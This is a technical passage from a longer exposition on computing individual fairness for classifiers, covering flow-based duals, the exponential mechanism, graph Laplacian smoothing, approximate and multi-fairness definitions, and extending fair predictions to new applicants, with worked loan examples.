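When a decision has only two outcomes and the outcome distance is total variation, the fairness linear programme has a special form that much faster algorithms can exploit. Let v(x) be the vendor's gain from approving person x, which is negative if approval would bring a loss. The programme is then

maximise Σ v(x) p(x)

subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x,y) for every ordered pair, and 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1

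We can add an imaginary applicant, the anchor, whose chance is fixed at 0. The limits p(x) ≥ 0 and p(x) ≤ 1 then become limits on the difference between x's chance and the anchor's, so every constraint in the programme limits the difference between two applicants' chances.

The dual of such a programme is a shipping problem. Each applicant the bank would like to approve supplies v(x) units of goods, and each applicant it would like to reject needs −v(x) units. Shipping a unit from x to y costs d(x,y). Surplus goods can go to the anchor at a cost of 1 per unit, and the anchor supplies any shortfall for free. Finding the cheapest plan is a minimum-cost flow problem, a heavily studied problem in computer science. The lowest total cost equals the bank's best fair gain.

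Half of this follows from the argument used for the earthmover distance. If h(x,y) is the amount shipped from x to y, with the anchor included,

Σ v(x) p(x) = Σ h(x,y) ( p(x) − p(y) ) ≤ Σ h(x,y) d(x,y)

where d also stands for the anchor's shipping costs. No fair classifier can therefore gain more than the cost of any shipping plan. Linear programming duality supplies the other half, that the best classifier and the cheapest plan meet.

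In the loan example, A supplies one unit, B needs 0.2 and C needs 0.5. The lowest-cost plan sends 0.2 to B at a cost of 0.10 per unit, 0.5 to C at 0.25, and the remaining 0.3 to the anchor at 1. The total cost is 0.02 + 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.445, which equals the gain found earlier. The amounts shipped are the multipliers used to prove that gain optimal.

The best general algorithms for minimum-cost flow long took about mn steps for a network with n points and m links, which is n³ when every pair has a link. Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, gave an exact algorithm that takes

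m^(1+o(1)) log U log C

steps, where U and C are the largest capacity and cost, and all the data are whole numbers. Distances with a fixed number of decimal places meet this requirement after multiplication by a power of ten. The o(1) in the exponent is a quantity that shrinks towards 0 as m grows, and "almost linear" refers to this. The bank still has to turn the cheapest plan into people's chances, but it can do so with a shortest-path calculation, which the same algorithm can perform at a similar cost.

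For a complete set of pairs, the bound becomes n^(2+o(1)). This is close to the best possible, because reading n²/2 distances already takes order n² steps. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier algorithm whose running time, apart from logarithmic factors, is m + n^1.5. When every pair has a link, m is much larger than n^1.5, so the earlier algorithm already took nearly quadratic time. The newer result helps when the network is sparse, as it is once a spanner replaces the full set of pairs. In theory, running an almost-linear flow algorithm on a spanner with shortened distances gives exactly fair chances in time almost linear in the number of people, for a fixed precision and doubling dimension.

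Global projection has a similar dual when each prediction is a single number. The amounts shipped show how much the predictions change. In the projection example, the plan ships 0.117 from A to B and 0.067 from A to C. Because the costs include the squares of these changes, the problem is no longer ordinary minimum-cost flow. Chen and colleagues extend their algorithm to costs that are convex functions of the flow on each link, so it can solve this problem to very high accuracy.

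These bounds describe growth and are a poor guide to actual running times. Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues (2026), in *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles from Distance Oracles*, write out the hidden factor for their own version, which is

e^( O( log^(20/21) m · log log m ) )

If the unstated constant were 1, this factor would be around 10³³ for a network with 500 billion links. It grows more slowly than any fixed power of m, as the theory requires, but no computer could run an algorithm that took that many steps.

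Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*, could not implement the 2022 algorithm faithfully, so they replaced its most elaborate parts with simpler rules that worked in experiments. They compared their program with two established solvers on twelve families of test networks. Its running time grew at about the same rate as that of the better of the two solvers on five families, and more slowly on two. It grew like m^1.04 in the most favourable family, against m^1.48 for the established solver, and like m^1.41 against m^1.23 in one of the unfavourable families. The program is less finely tuned than the established solvers, and on two networks it returned a plan that was not the cheapest. A bank with a two-outcome problem today would probably do best with an ordinary flow solver, which exploits structure that general-purpose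 software ignores.

*Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs* (Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak, 2026) achieves a running time of n^(2+o(1)) without interior-point methods. It uses the classical approach of repeatedly improving a plan along routes in the network, for which the best bound on exact minimum-cost flow had stood since 1987. Kyng and colleagues' algorithm can update its answer as links are added one at a time, and it detects when the lowest cost has fallen to a chosen threshold. A regulator could use it to keep adding comparisons within a fixed group of people and learn when the vendor's best gain had dropped to that threshold. The algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem of new applicants, because each one also brings a new supply or demand.

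The link to flow depends on each constraint being a difference between two unknowns. Under total variation with three or more outcomes, the limit on each pair applies to a sum of gaps across outcomes, so the dual is no longer a shipping problem. With the log-ratio distance and two outcomes, each constraint multiplies one person's chance by e^d(x,y). The dual is then a generalised flow, in which the amount of goods can grow or shrink on the way. *Generalized Flow in Nearly-linear Time on Moderately Dense Graphs* (2025) covers such problems. None of these shortcuts applies directly to the 66 market segments in the credit-card case, though a spanner still would.

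### The exponential mechanism

Dwork and colleagues propose a faster route that involves no optimisation. They borrow the exponential mechanism from differential privacy and use it to give each person x a random representative y from the population, with probability

E(x)(y) = e^(−d(x,y)) / Z_x, where Z_x = Σ e^(−d(x,y)), summed over all y

So the outcomes are people, and the loss is the distance between a person and their representative. Closer people are more likely to be chosen as the representative, but everyone has some chance.

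*Fairness through awareness* cites a lemma stating that this mechanism satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the log-ratio distance. As written, the formula guarantees only that the log-ratio distance is at most twice the permitted distance, because Z_x also changes from person to person. Suppose 100 identical people are at distance 1 from one other person. That person is about 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as their own representative as to be chosen as the representative of any given one of the 100. The log-ratio distance is therefore at least ln 7.2, or about 1.98, where the limit is 1. Halving the exponent to −d(x,y)/2, both in the numerator and in Z_x, restores the guarantee and changes the bounds on the loss only by constants.

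With the halved exponent, someone whose only neighbours are at distances 1 and 3 has a weight of 1, and the neighbours have weights of 0.607 and 0.223. The corresponding probabilities are about 55%, 33% and 12%, and the expected distance to the representative is 0.70.

Classifying one person takes only n distances and n exponentials. Classifying everyone still requires computing a distance for every pair, but the computer does very little work on each and can discard one person's distances before starting on the next. If the bank keeps a fixed list of possible representatives, it can also classify a new applicant without changing anyone else's chances.

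The vendor can then apply any rule it likes to the representative, even a sharp cutoff, because further processing can't make a fair classifier unfair. But the mechanism selects representatives without regard to the vendor's interests, whereas the linear programme would serve those interests as well as the metric allows. How much the vendor loses by this depends on how far the representatives tend to be from the people they represent.

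Theorem 5.2 of the 2012 paper shows that the average distance to a representative stays below a constant, however large the population, if the doubling dimension is bounded and no two people are closer than some fixed positive distance. This holds because the number of people within distance r grows at most like a fixed power of r, while the probability of choosing any one person falls exponentially with distance, so distant people contribute little in total.

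This is most useful when the population is spread over distances much larger than 1. If no two people are more than distance 1 apart, the original weights all lie between 0.37 and 1, and the representative is almost a random member of the population. The average distance is small, as the theorem guarantees, but the vendor learns almost nothing about the applicant.

The constant also grows very quickly with the dimension. The bound in the proof includes the factorial (k′ + 2)!, where k′ is at most a constant times k. The factorial is 24 when k′ is 2 and about 479 million when k′ is 10. Real populations contain near-duplicates, which can violate the condition that people are not too close together. Dwork and colleagues suggest choosing a well-separated subset that includes a neighbour within ε of every person in the population, and giving each person that neighbour's chances. This adds ε to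 the average loss and loosens the Lipschitz condition to d(x,y) + 2ε, so two nearly identical people assigned to different neighbours can get noticeably different chances.

Theorem 5.3 shows that part of the loss is unavoidable. For every k ≥ 2, there are populations with doubling dimension of order k where the average loss is at least proportional to k. This holds for any classifier that is fair under the log-ratio distance and chooses representatives from the population. The linear programme is subject to the same bound, however long it runs.

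The proof places people at random on a high-dimensional sphere, where someone can have around 2^(2k) others within distance k, all far from one another. If fair representatives were usually very close to the people they represented, a large share of those others would have at least an even chance of a representative in their own immediate neighbourhood. The Lipschitz condition would then give the person in the middle a chance of at least e^(−k)/2 of a representative in each of those neighbourhoods. There are so many neighbourhoods that these chances would add up to more than 100% once k is large enough, which is impossible.

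A high doubling dimension therefore makes fair decisions harder to compute and less useful to the vendor. The lower bound on the loss grows linearly with k, while the upper bound grows at least exponentially. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether a better mechanism could narrow this gap.

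## Weaker requirements: fewer pairs, nearby pairs and people outside the data

A spanner reduces the number of limits a solver has to handle, but every pair of people still ends up within its limit or very close to it. Later researchers reduced the computation further by weakening the requirements. The simplest way is to drop the limits on pairs who are far apart.

### Nearby pairs

Petersen and colleagues call this local individual fairness. The Lipschitz condition applies only to pairs no further apart than a chosen threshold τ:

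D(f_i, f_j) ≤ L·d(x_i, x_j) for every pair with d(x_i, x_j) ≤ τ

An earlier example had two nearly identical applicants and two very different ones. With L = 1, global projection halved the gap between the similar pair, as intended, but also moved the other two much closer together. If only the similar pair is within the threshold, projection still halves that pair's gap but no longer moves the other two closer together.

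How much the local rule relaxes the global condition depends on who is in the population. If the distances come from a single credit score and there are applicants at every score, the limits between neighbours imply all the others, so the local rule is as strict as the global one. It is looser only where the population has gaps, or where every route through nearby people is longer than the direct distance.

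A local correction can also create new violations. The three loan applicants A, B and C had predictions of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40, and distances of 0.10 between A and B, 0.20 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. With a threshold of 0.10, only the limit on A and B remains, and projection moves their predictions to 0.75 and 0.65 while C stays at 0.40. This widens the gap between B and C from 0.10 to 0.25, above their limit of 0.20.

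For their theory, Petersen and colleagues use a definition with no threshold. It requires the classifier's steepness, averaged over the population, to be at most L. Steepness at a given person is how fast predictions change per unit of distance among people extremely close by. The global condition limits steepness everywhere, whereas a classifier with a steepness of 0.5 for 99% of people and 20 for the remaining 1% averages about 0.7 and so meets the average condition with L = 1.

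Taken literally, the average would allow a sharp cutoff, because the steepness is 0 for everyone except people exactly at the cutoff. Petersen and colleagues' theorem rules this out by assuming smooth predictions. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues require the Lipschitz condition to hold only within some neighbourhood of each person, and they describe this version as a bridge between the strict condition and a more manageable one. Any smooth curve meets that requirement, however steep, so in practice the threshold and the value of L determine how strict a local rule is.

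### The graph Laplacian method

Petersen and colleagues do not impose even the local limits directly. They represent people as points in a network and link each pair within the threshold, with a weight

W_ij = exp(−θ d(x_i, x_j)²) if d(x_i, x_j) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

where θ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With the settings they chose for their experiments, every linked pair had a weight above 0.9, so the network recorded little more than who was linked to whom. The weights can also come from a human judge, who marks each pair 1 for "treat alike" or 0. The judge then never has to put a number on a distance.

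The method looks for new predictions f that stay close to the model's predictions ŷ and vary little across the links:

minimise Σ (f_i − ŷ_i)² + λ Σ W_ij (f_i − f_j)²

The first sum runs over people and the second over pairs. The number λ sets how much weight fairness gets. The second sum is what mathematicians call a graph Laplacian penalty. Its matrix, G, has each person's total link weight on the diagonal and −W_ij everywhere else. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the answer in one formula, where I is the identity matrix:

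f = (I + λG)⁻¹ ŷ

With no constraints left, a computer only has to solve a system of linear equations, but the method doesn't guarantee that any particular pair will end up within its limit. If A and B are linked to each other with weight 1 and to nobody else, the method divides the gap between them by 1 + 2λ. With λ = 1, their gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.133, still above the permitted 0.10. With λ = 1.5, it shrinks to exactly 0.10. But the same λ would shrink a gap of 0.80 only to 0.20, twice the limit, and would cut a gap of 0.08, already within the limit, to 0.02.

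The correction is also stronger in crowded parts of the population. In a cluster of k identical people, all linked with weight 1, the method divides every gap by 1 + kλ. With λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.40 between two people with no other links falls only to 0.33, while the same gap inside a cluster of 100 falls to 0.04. Petersen and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of people grows and the weights concentrate on closer pairs, the penalty approaches the average squared steepness, multiplied at each point by the density of people there. Members of a small minority may fall in a thinly populated region and so get less protection. A second version of the method rescales the weights to cancel the effect of density, which enforces fairness equally everywhere.

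### Words and names

The main comparison with global projection uses a neural network that labels words as positive or negative. Petersen and colleagues trained it on 5,961 labelled words, each represented by 300 numbers, and found that it gave different scores to people's names, though a fair model should score all names about the same. The researchers built the similarity metric from a separate list of baby names popular in New York City and made it ignore the 50 directions in which those names varied most.

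The test set contained 663 ordinary words, used to measure accuracy, and 94 names, used to measure fairness. Of the names, 49 were popular among white Americans and 45 among African Americans. Global projection took 422 seconds, and the Laplacian formula took 0.02 seconds. At the same accuracy, both versions of the Laplacian method also left less variation among the names and a smaller gap between the two groups' average scores than global projection did. The ordinary version reduced the variation more and the rescaled version reduced the gap more, roughly as the theory about density predicts.

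To find out why, Petersen and colleagues took Laplacian predictions with 95% accuracy and checked them against the global limits for L = 2.25, where global projection reached only 89.4%. The predictions broke many limits, but almost all of the broken limits were for pairs at distances of 6 or more. Nearly all pairs of names were closer than that, and no pair of names broke its limit. So global projection had lost accuracy by enforcing similarity between words that nobody considered similar.

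The task suits a local method unusually well because the metric ignores most of what distinguishes names, so items that should get equal scores are close together almost by construction. But a local rule does not help two people whom a biased metric has placed far apart.

The ratio of running times may also overstate how much longer global fairness has to take. The 422 seconds came from one general-purpose program, CVXPY, given all the constraints at once. Constraint generation or a solver built for this kind of problem might take far less time.

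### BERT and larger datasets

Global projection was too slow for the other two experiments, so Petersen and colleagues compared the Laplacian method with the uncorrected model and with SenSeI, an earlier method that builds fairness into training. Both experiments used BERT, a 2018 model, and are now mainly of historical interest.

In the first, Bios, BERT predicted a person's occupation from a short biography, with 28 options. A prediction counted as consistent if it stayed the same after the researchers swapped the gender pronouns and the name. In the second, Toxicity, the task was to identify abusive online comments, and BERT had learned to associate words such as "gay" with abuse. A prediction counted as consistent only if it stayed the same for all 50 identity words on a list. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

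| | Bios, accuracy | Bios, consistency | Toxicity, accuracy | Toxicity, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected BERT | 84.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Laplacian | 83.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Laplacian, rescaled | 83.4% | 98.8% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% |

These gains in consistency are large and the loss of accuracy is small, but the experiment probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The dataset contained both the original biographies and their altered versions when the method smoothed the predictions. The method had no list of these pairs, but the researchers had learned the metric from such pairs, so each biography was likely to be close to its altered version. A real applicant's biography would have no altered version in the data, so its prediction would depend on whichever real people were nearby.

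For large datasets, even the one-line formula is too expensive, because inverting the matrix takes order n³ steps. Petersen and colleagues instead updated one person at a time, replacing each prediction with a weighted average of the model's original prediction and the neighbours' current ones:

f_i ← (ŷ_i + λ Σ W_ij f_j) / (1 + λ Σ W_ij)

Ten passes through the data were enough. They took 4,569 seconds for the 78,686 biographies and 12,200 seconds for the 235,842 comments. With a tenth as many comments they took 111 seconds, so the time grew roughly with the square of the number of people. The method ignores distant pairs in the result, but it still has to examine them to identify them as distant.

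Researchers have also used Laplacian penalties on data that already form a network, where graph neural networks learn from the links between people. *SaGIF* (2025) presents these penalties as the common core of existing methods for making such models individually fair. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses networks where similarity information is available for only some pairs.

### Comparing each person with a local average

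A list of violated pairs does not show which of the two people the classifier treated oddly. Zhao and Ng proposed a measure that gives each person a score of their own. They compare a person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within the threshold, including the person:

score_i = | f_i − Σ P_ij f_j |

The weights P_ij are the W_ij rescaled to add up to 1 for each person. A high score means that a person's prediction is far from those of similar people. Zhao and Ng use the term "local predictive consistency" for the goal of keeping these scores low.

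If the local Lipschitz condition holds, nobody's score can exceed L·τ, because every neighbour's prediction is within that amount of the person's own. A score within that limit doesn't show that the condition holds, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally weighted neighbours at 0.1 and 0.9 has a score of 0, although each neighbour is 0.4 away. A person with no neighbours also scores 0, and Zhao and Ng warn against reading that as evidence of fairness. The score also depends on who else is in the comparison group, so it can change even when the person's own prediction doesn't.

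They used the score as a penalty during training on seven datasets covering income, reoffending, salaries, medical charges and survival times. The table gives results for the Adult census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. SenSR is another earlier training method. The last three rows use the settings that came closest to SenSeI's share of scores above 0.005.

| | Balanced accuracy | People scoring above 0.005 | People scoring above 0.001 |
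|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% | 48.1% |
| Laplacian penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Local average of probabilities | 73.7% | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| Local average of logits | 73.5% | 17.7% | 32.0% |

The new penalty beats SenSeI on accuracy and consistency, but its results barely differ from those of the Laplacian penalty, which is designed for pairs. Zhao and Ng do not claim that the new penalty is better on every dataset.

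The scores in the table measure what the method trains for, so the researchers also measured the average gap between linked people directly. On Adult, the strongest penalty they tried reduced it from 0.26 to 0.20. That is still an average difference of 20 points in predicted probability between people whom the metric treats as comparable, which seems inconsistent with scores below half a point for four people in five. Gaps that cancel out and people with few neighbours could both contribute to the discrepancy. On the medical charges, the average gap fell by 98%. Linked people's predicted charges had typically differed by a factor of about 2.2, and afterwards they differed by about 2%, but a model that predicts nearly the same charge for everyone would also have gaps this small.

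Zhao and Ng also applied a similar measure that Waller and co-authors published in 2025, which uses yes/no decisions and an unweighted average over a fixed number of nearest neighbours. On Adult, average consistency by this measure rose from 0.89 to 0.95 as the penalty increased. But individuals' scores on the two measures were only modestly correlated on Adult and, in many configurations, almost unrelated on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. A person complaining of inconsistent treatment could therefore have a strong case by one measure and none by the other.

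### Most pairs

The methods so far correct predictions for a known set of people or train on one. A classifier can satisfy every limit in that set and still mistreat a small group that happens not to be in it. Rothblum and Yona wanted a requirement that carries over to the whole population, and to get it they allow a small share of violations. A classifier that gives person x a chance p(x) is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and y drawn at random from the population,

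Pr[ |p(x) − p(y)| > d(x,y) + γ ] ≤ α

With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, at most one pair in a hundred may exceed its limit by more than five percentage points. Setting both to 0 restores the original condition, except for pairs that have no chance of being drawn.

Rothblum and Yona estimate the share of violations by dividing a sample of people into disjoint pairs, so that each person appears in only one pair. A sample of 1,000 people then gives 500 independent checks. The same sample contains 499,500 pairs in total, but checks on all of them would not be independent, because one oddly treated person can produce a violation with everybody else. Checking every pair would also work, though the guarantee they can prove would not improve any faster as the sample grows. An auditor who draws 10,000 disjoint pairs at random and finds no violation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of all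 pairs violate the condition, however large the population is.

Testing one finished classifier is easier than learning one, because a learning algorithm searches through many classifiers and might pick one that looks fair only by luck. The generalisation theorem covers this case. It assumes that the set of possible classifiers is not too flexible, as measured by its Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the set can fit random noise. If that complexity is r/√m for a sample of m people, then a sample of order

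m = r² ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² ε_γ²)

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set that is (α, γ)-fair on the sample is also (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ)-fair in the population. Halving both error terms requires sixteen times as many people.

Small groups can lose all protection under this weaker requirement. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population, a random pair includes one of its members with a probability of just under 1%. With α = 0.01, a classifier may therefore violate the condition in every comparison that involves the group. In a population of a million, the bank could reject all 5,000 members of the group even if they are identical to applicants it accepts. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect individuals or small groups.

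Much more protection can be lost when few pairs of people are similar. Suppose a population has 100 equal clusters, with a distance of 0 within each cluster and 1 between clusters. Only pairs within a cluster can violate the condition, and a random pair falls in the same cluster 1% of the time. With α = 0.01, every classifier therefore passes, even one that ignores the metric. A regulator who uses this definition has to set α well below the share of pairs that are similar.

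Rothblum and Yona also restate the guarantee in terms of individual people. If α₁ times α₂ is at least α, at most a share α₁ of the population can suffer violations in comparisons with more than a share α₂ of it. With α = 0.01, at most 10% of people can be treated unfairly relative to more than 10% of the population, and at most 2% relative to more than half. This protects every sufficiently large group, even if no one names the groups in advance.

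Counting violations makes the optimisation problem hard, because the average of two classifiers with few violations can have more violations than either. Rothblum and Yona's algorithm instead limits the average amount by which the difference in a pair's treatment exceeds the distance between them. To guarantee α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, it keeps this average at or below their product, 0.0005. This limit rules out some classifiers that the definition would allow, so the algorithm's accuracy is guaranteed to be close only to that of the best classifier under a stricter standard. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for linear and logistic models, though for logistic models the time grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve.

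### A task on which perfect fairness is out of reach

Allowing violations also makes some otherwise intractable tasks feasible. Rothblum and Yona construct a problem that is trivial without fairness, and a metric under which no efficient learning algorithm can solve it without ever violating the condition.

In a simplified version, each person has 100 yes/no features, and the correct decision is the value of the first one. The distance between any two different people who need the same decision is 1. For two people who need opposite decisions, the metric takes the pattern of which of the other 99 features they differ on and feeds it into a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short string into a longer one that looks random. The distance is 0 if the output matches a published string and 1 otherwise.

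If the published string is the generator's output on a secret pattern, every person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 who needs the opposite decision. A perfectly fair classifier must treat the two alike, so it is wrong half the time on average. If the string is truly random, almost certainly no pattern produces it, so all distances are 1 and the simple rule based on the first feature is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate.

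If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two cases apart, even with the full description of the metric. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on their existence. An algorithm that must avoid every violation therefore has to act as if the counterparts exist, so it produces a nearly useless classifier even when they don't.

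This is consistent with the efficiency result of Dwork and colleagues, because their linear programme would have to list all 2^100 possible people. The metric is artificial, as Rothblum and Yona say, and a more natural one might be easier to handle.

Approximate fairness avoids the difficulty because a random pair will almost never consist of two counterparts. An approximately fair algorithm can therefore use the first feature and be right every time. But if the counterparts exist, the algorithm treats everyone in the population differently from someone identical to them, and it still meets the definition for any α that an auditor could measure.

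### Averages when the metric is unknown

Rothblum and Yona assume that the algorithm has access to every distance. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume that it can get distances from a panel for only a limited number of randomly drawn pairs, and that these distances may be noisy. They make no assumption about the metric's form, so the algorithm may be unable to learn it.

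Their requirement, metric multifairness, uses a collection of comparison sets. Each set S is a set of pairs, such as all pairs of one woman and one man with the same level of education. For every set in the collection, the average gap in predictions may exceed the average distance by no more than a small tolerance t:

average over S of |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ average over S of d(x,y) + t

If each pair were its own set in the collection, this would be the original condition with a tolerance added. The panel could never judge every pair, so each set must contain some minimum share of the pairs the panel might see.

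Sets based only on broad groups would give little protection. Suppose people in group P have better credit than people in group Q, and the average distance between the groups is 0.3. A bank could give everyone in P a 0.3 higher chance of a loan than everyone in Q. Well-qualified members of Q would then do worse than equally qualified members of P, even though the average over all pairs would meet the requirement. If the collection also includes the set of pairs with one well-qualified person from each group, whose average distance is close to 0, the bank has to treat those people almost equally.

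Kim and colleagues show that limiting the average gap in predictions across a set of similar pairs also protects most of the individual pairs. If the average distance in the set is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03, the average gap is at most 0.05, so at most a quarter of the pairs can have a gap above 0.20. The limit protects individual pairs much less in a set that mixes similar and dissimilar pairs. If half the pairs are at distance 0 and half at 0.4, a classifier can meet the requirement while giving the identical people a gap of 0.4 and the different people no gap.

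The collection should therefore contain a great many overlapping sets. Kim and colleagues suggest including every set that a simple rule can pick out, such as a short decision tree or a combination of a few features. The number of answers needed from the panel grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a million sets to a trillion only doubles it. Halving the tolerance quadruples it. Kim and colleagues also prove that this dependence is nearly unavoidable, because an algorithm that uses far fewer answers must produce predictions hardly better than it could have made with none.

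Their algorithm improves a classifier in small steps. Before each step, it looks for a set that clearly violates the requirement. If it finds one, the step reduces that violation; otherwise, the step reduces the loss. The final classifier is the average of the versions that had no clear violation. The number of steps does not depend on the number of sets, but the time each search takes does. Kim and colleagues show how to speed up the search when an efficient algorithm exists for learning the rules that define the sets. They also prove that, without some assumption of this kind, no efficient method works for every collection of sets, again assuming one-way functions exist.

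The same algorithm can correct an existing model by moving its predictions for N people to the closest predictions that satisfy multifairness. This needs answers about only a small sample of pairs, while global projection needs them for every pair, but the guarantee covers averages instead of individuals. The correction applies only to those N people. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how rich a collection would be practical with real panels.

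Kim and colleagues consider approximate metric-fairness the stricter of the two relaxations because it covers every large enough group, not only the sets in a collection. But it requires somebody to supply the whole metric, which institutions may find harder than accepting a weaker guarantee.

### People outside the data

Global projection and the fairness linear programme return predictions only for the people on their lists. When a decision has two outcomes, or each prediction is a single number, a bank can extend them to a new applicant without revising anyone else's. For a new person x, the limits with the n people already on the list leave the range between

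max over i of ( f_i − L·d(x, x_i) ) and min over i of ( f_i + L·d(x, x_i) )

The range is never empty if the metric obeys the triangle inequality. For any two people i and j on the list,

f_i − f_j ≤ L·d(x_i, x_j) ≤ L·d(x_i, x) + L·d(x, x_j)

and rearranging this shows that no lower limit can exceed an upper one. This is the core of the McShane–Whitney theorem from 1934, which Gottlieb and colleagues use to predict values at new points.

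Projection with L = 1 gave the three loan applicants, A, B and C, predictions of 0.717, 0.617 and 0.467. Suppose a fourth person applies, at distances of 0.15 from A, 0.10 from B and 0.20 from C. The new prediction must be at least 0.567 to be close enough to A's and at most 0.667 to be close enough to C's, so the bank can choose any value in that range.

The extension preserves fairness, but it cannot make the prediction accurate. If the fourth applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.95, the bank still cannot predict more than 0.667, because it has already made predictions for similar people. Gottlieb and colleagues prove bounds on the error at new points, but the error term grows exponentially with the doubling dimension. The bounds also assume that the sample contains real outcomes, so they don't apply when it contains predictions kept close to a biased model's.

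The condition can also fail between two newcomers. If two nearly identical people apply after the fourth applicant's range was calculated, and both have about the same range, the bank could give one of them 0.567 and the other 0.667. Gottlieb and colleagues warn that predictions computed separately for two new points may violate the condition. One solution is to use the same formula for everyone, such as the lowest permitted value or the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, here 0.617. With either formula, any two newcomers also satisfy the condition. The bank could instead add each newcomer to the list before considering the next, which lets it choose any value within each range, but then people's chances depend on who applied first.

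Finding the range for one newcomer takes only n distances. Gottlieb and colleagues compare the newcomer with each person on the list by dividing the difference between their values by the distance between them, and prefer the value that makes the largest of these ratios as small as possible. *Non-parametric Binary regression in metric spaces with KL loss*, a 2020 paper that uses the same rule, notes that computing this value by brute force takes order n² steps, because it depends on one pair of people on the list and the computer tries every pair. Gottlieb and colleagues' approximate method takes time proportional to ln n when the accuracy and doubling dimension are fixed.

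For a person outside the data, the Laplacian method runs a single update of the kind it uses for large datasets and keeps everyone else's prediction fixed. The result is a compromise between the model's prediction for that person and the neighbours' predictions, but the method doesn't limit how far it can be from any one neighbour's. A person with no neighbours within the threshold keeps the model's original prediction.

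With three or more outcomes, a fair extension may not exist. Suppose a tracking company assigns three visitors to three different market segments with certainty. This is fair under total variation because the visitors are all at distance 1 from one another. A fourth visitor is at distance 0.5 from each of them. To be treated fairly relative to all three, this visitor must have at least a 50% chance of being assigned to each segment, but those chances would add up to at least 150%. The company would have to change its treatment of the first three visitors, which it cannot do if they have already seen their credit-card offers.
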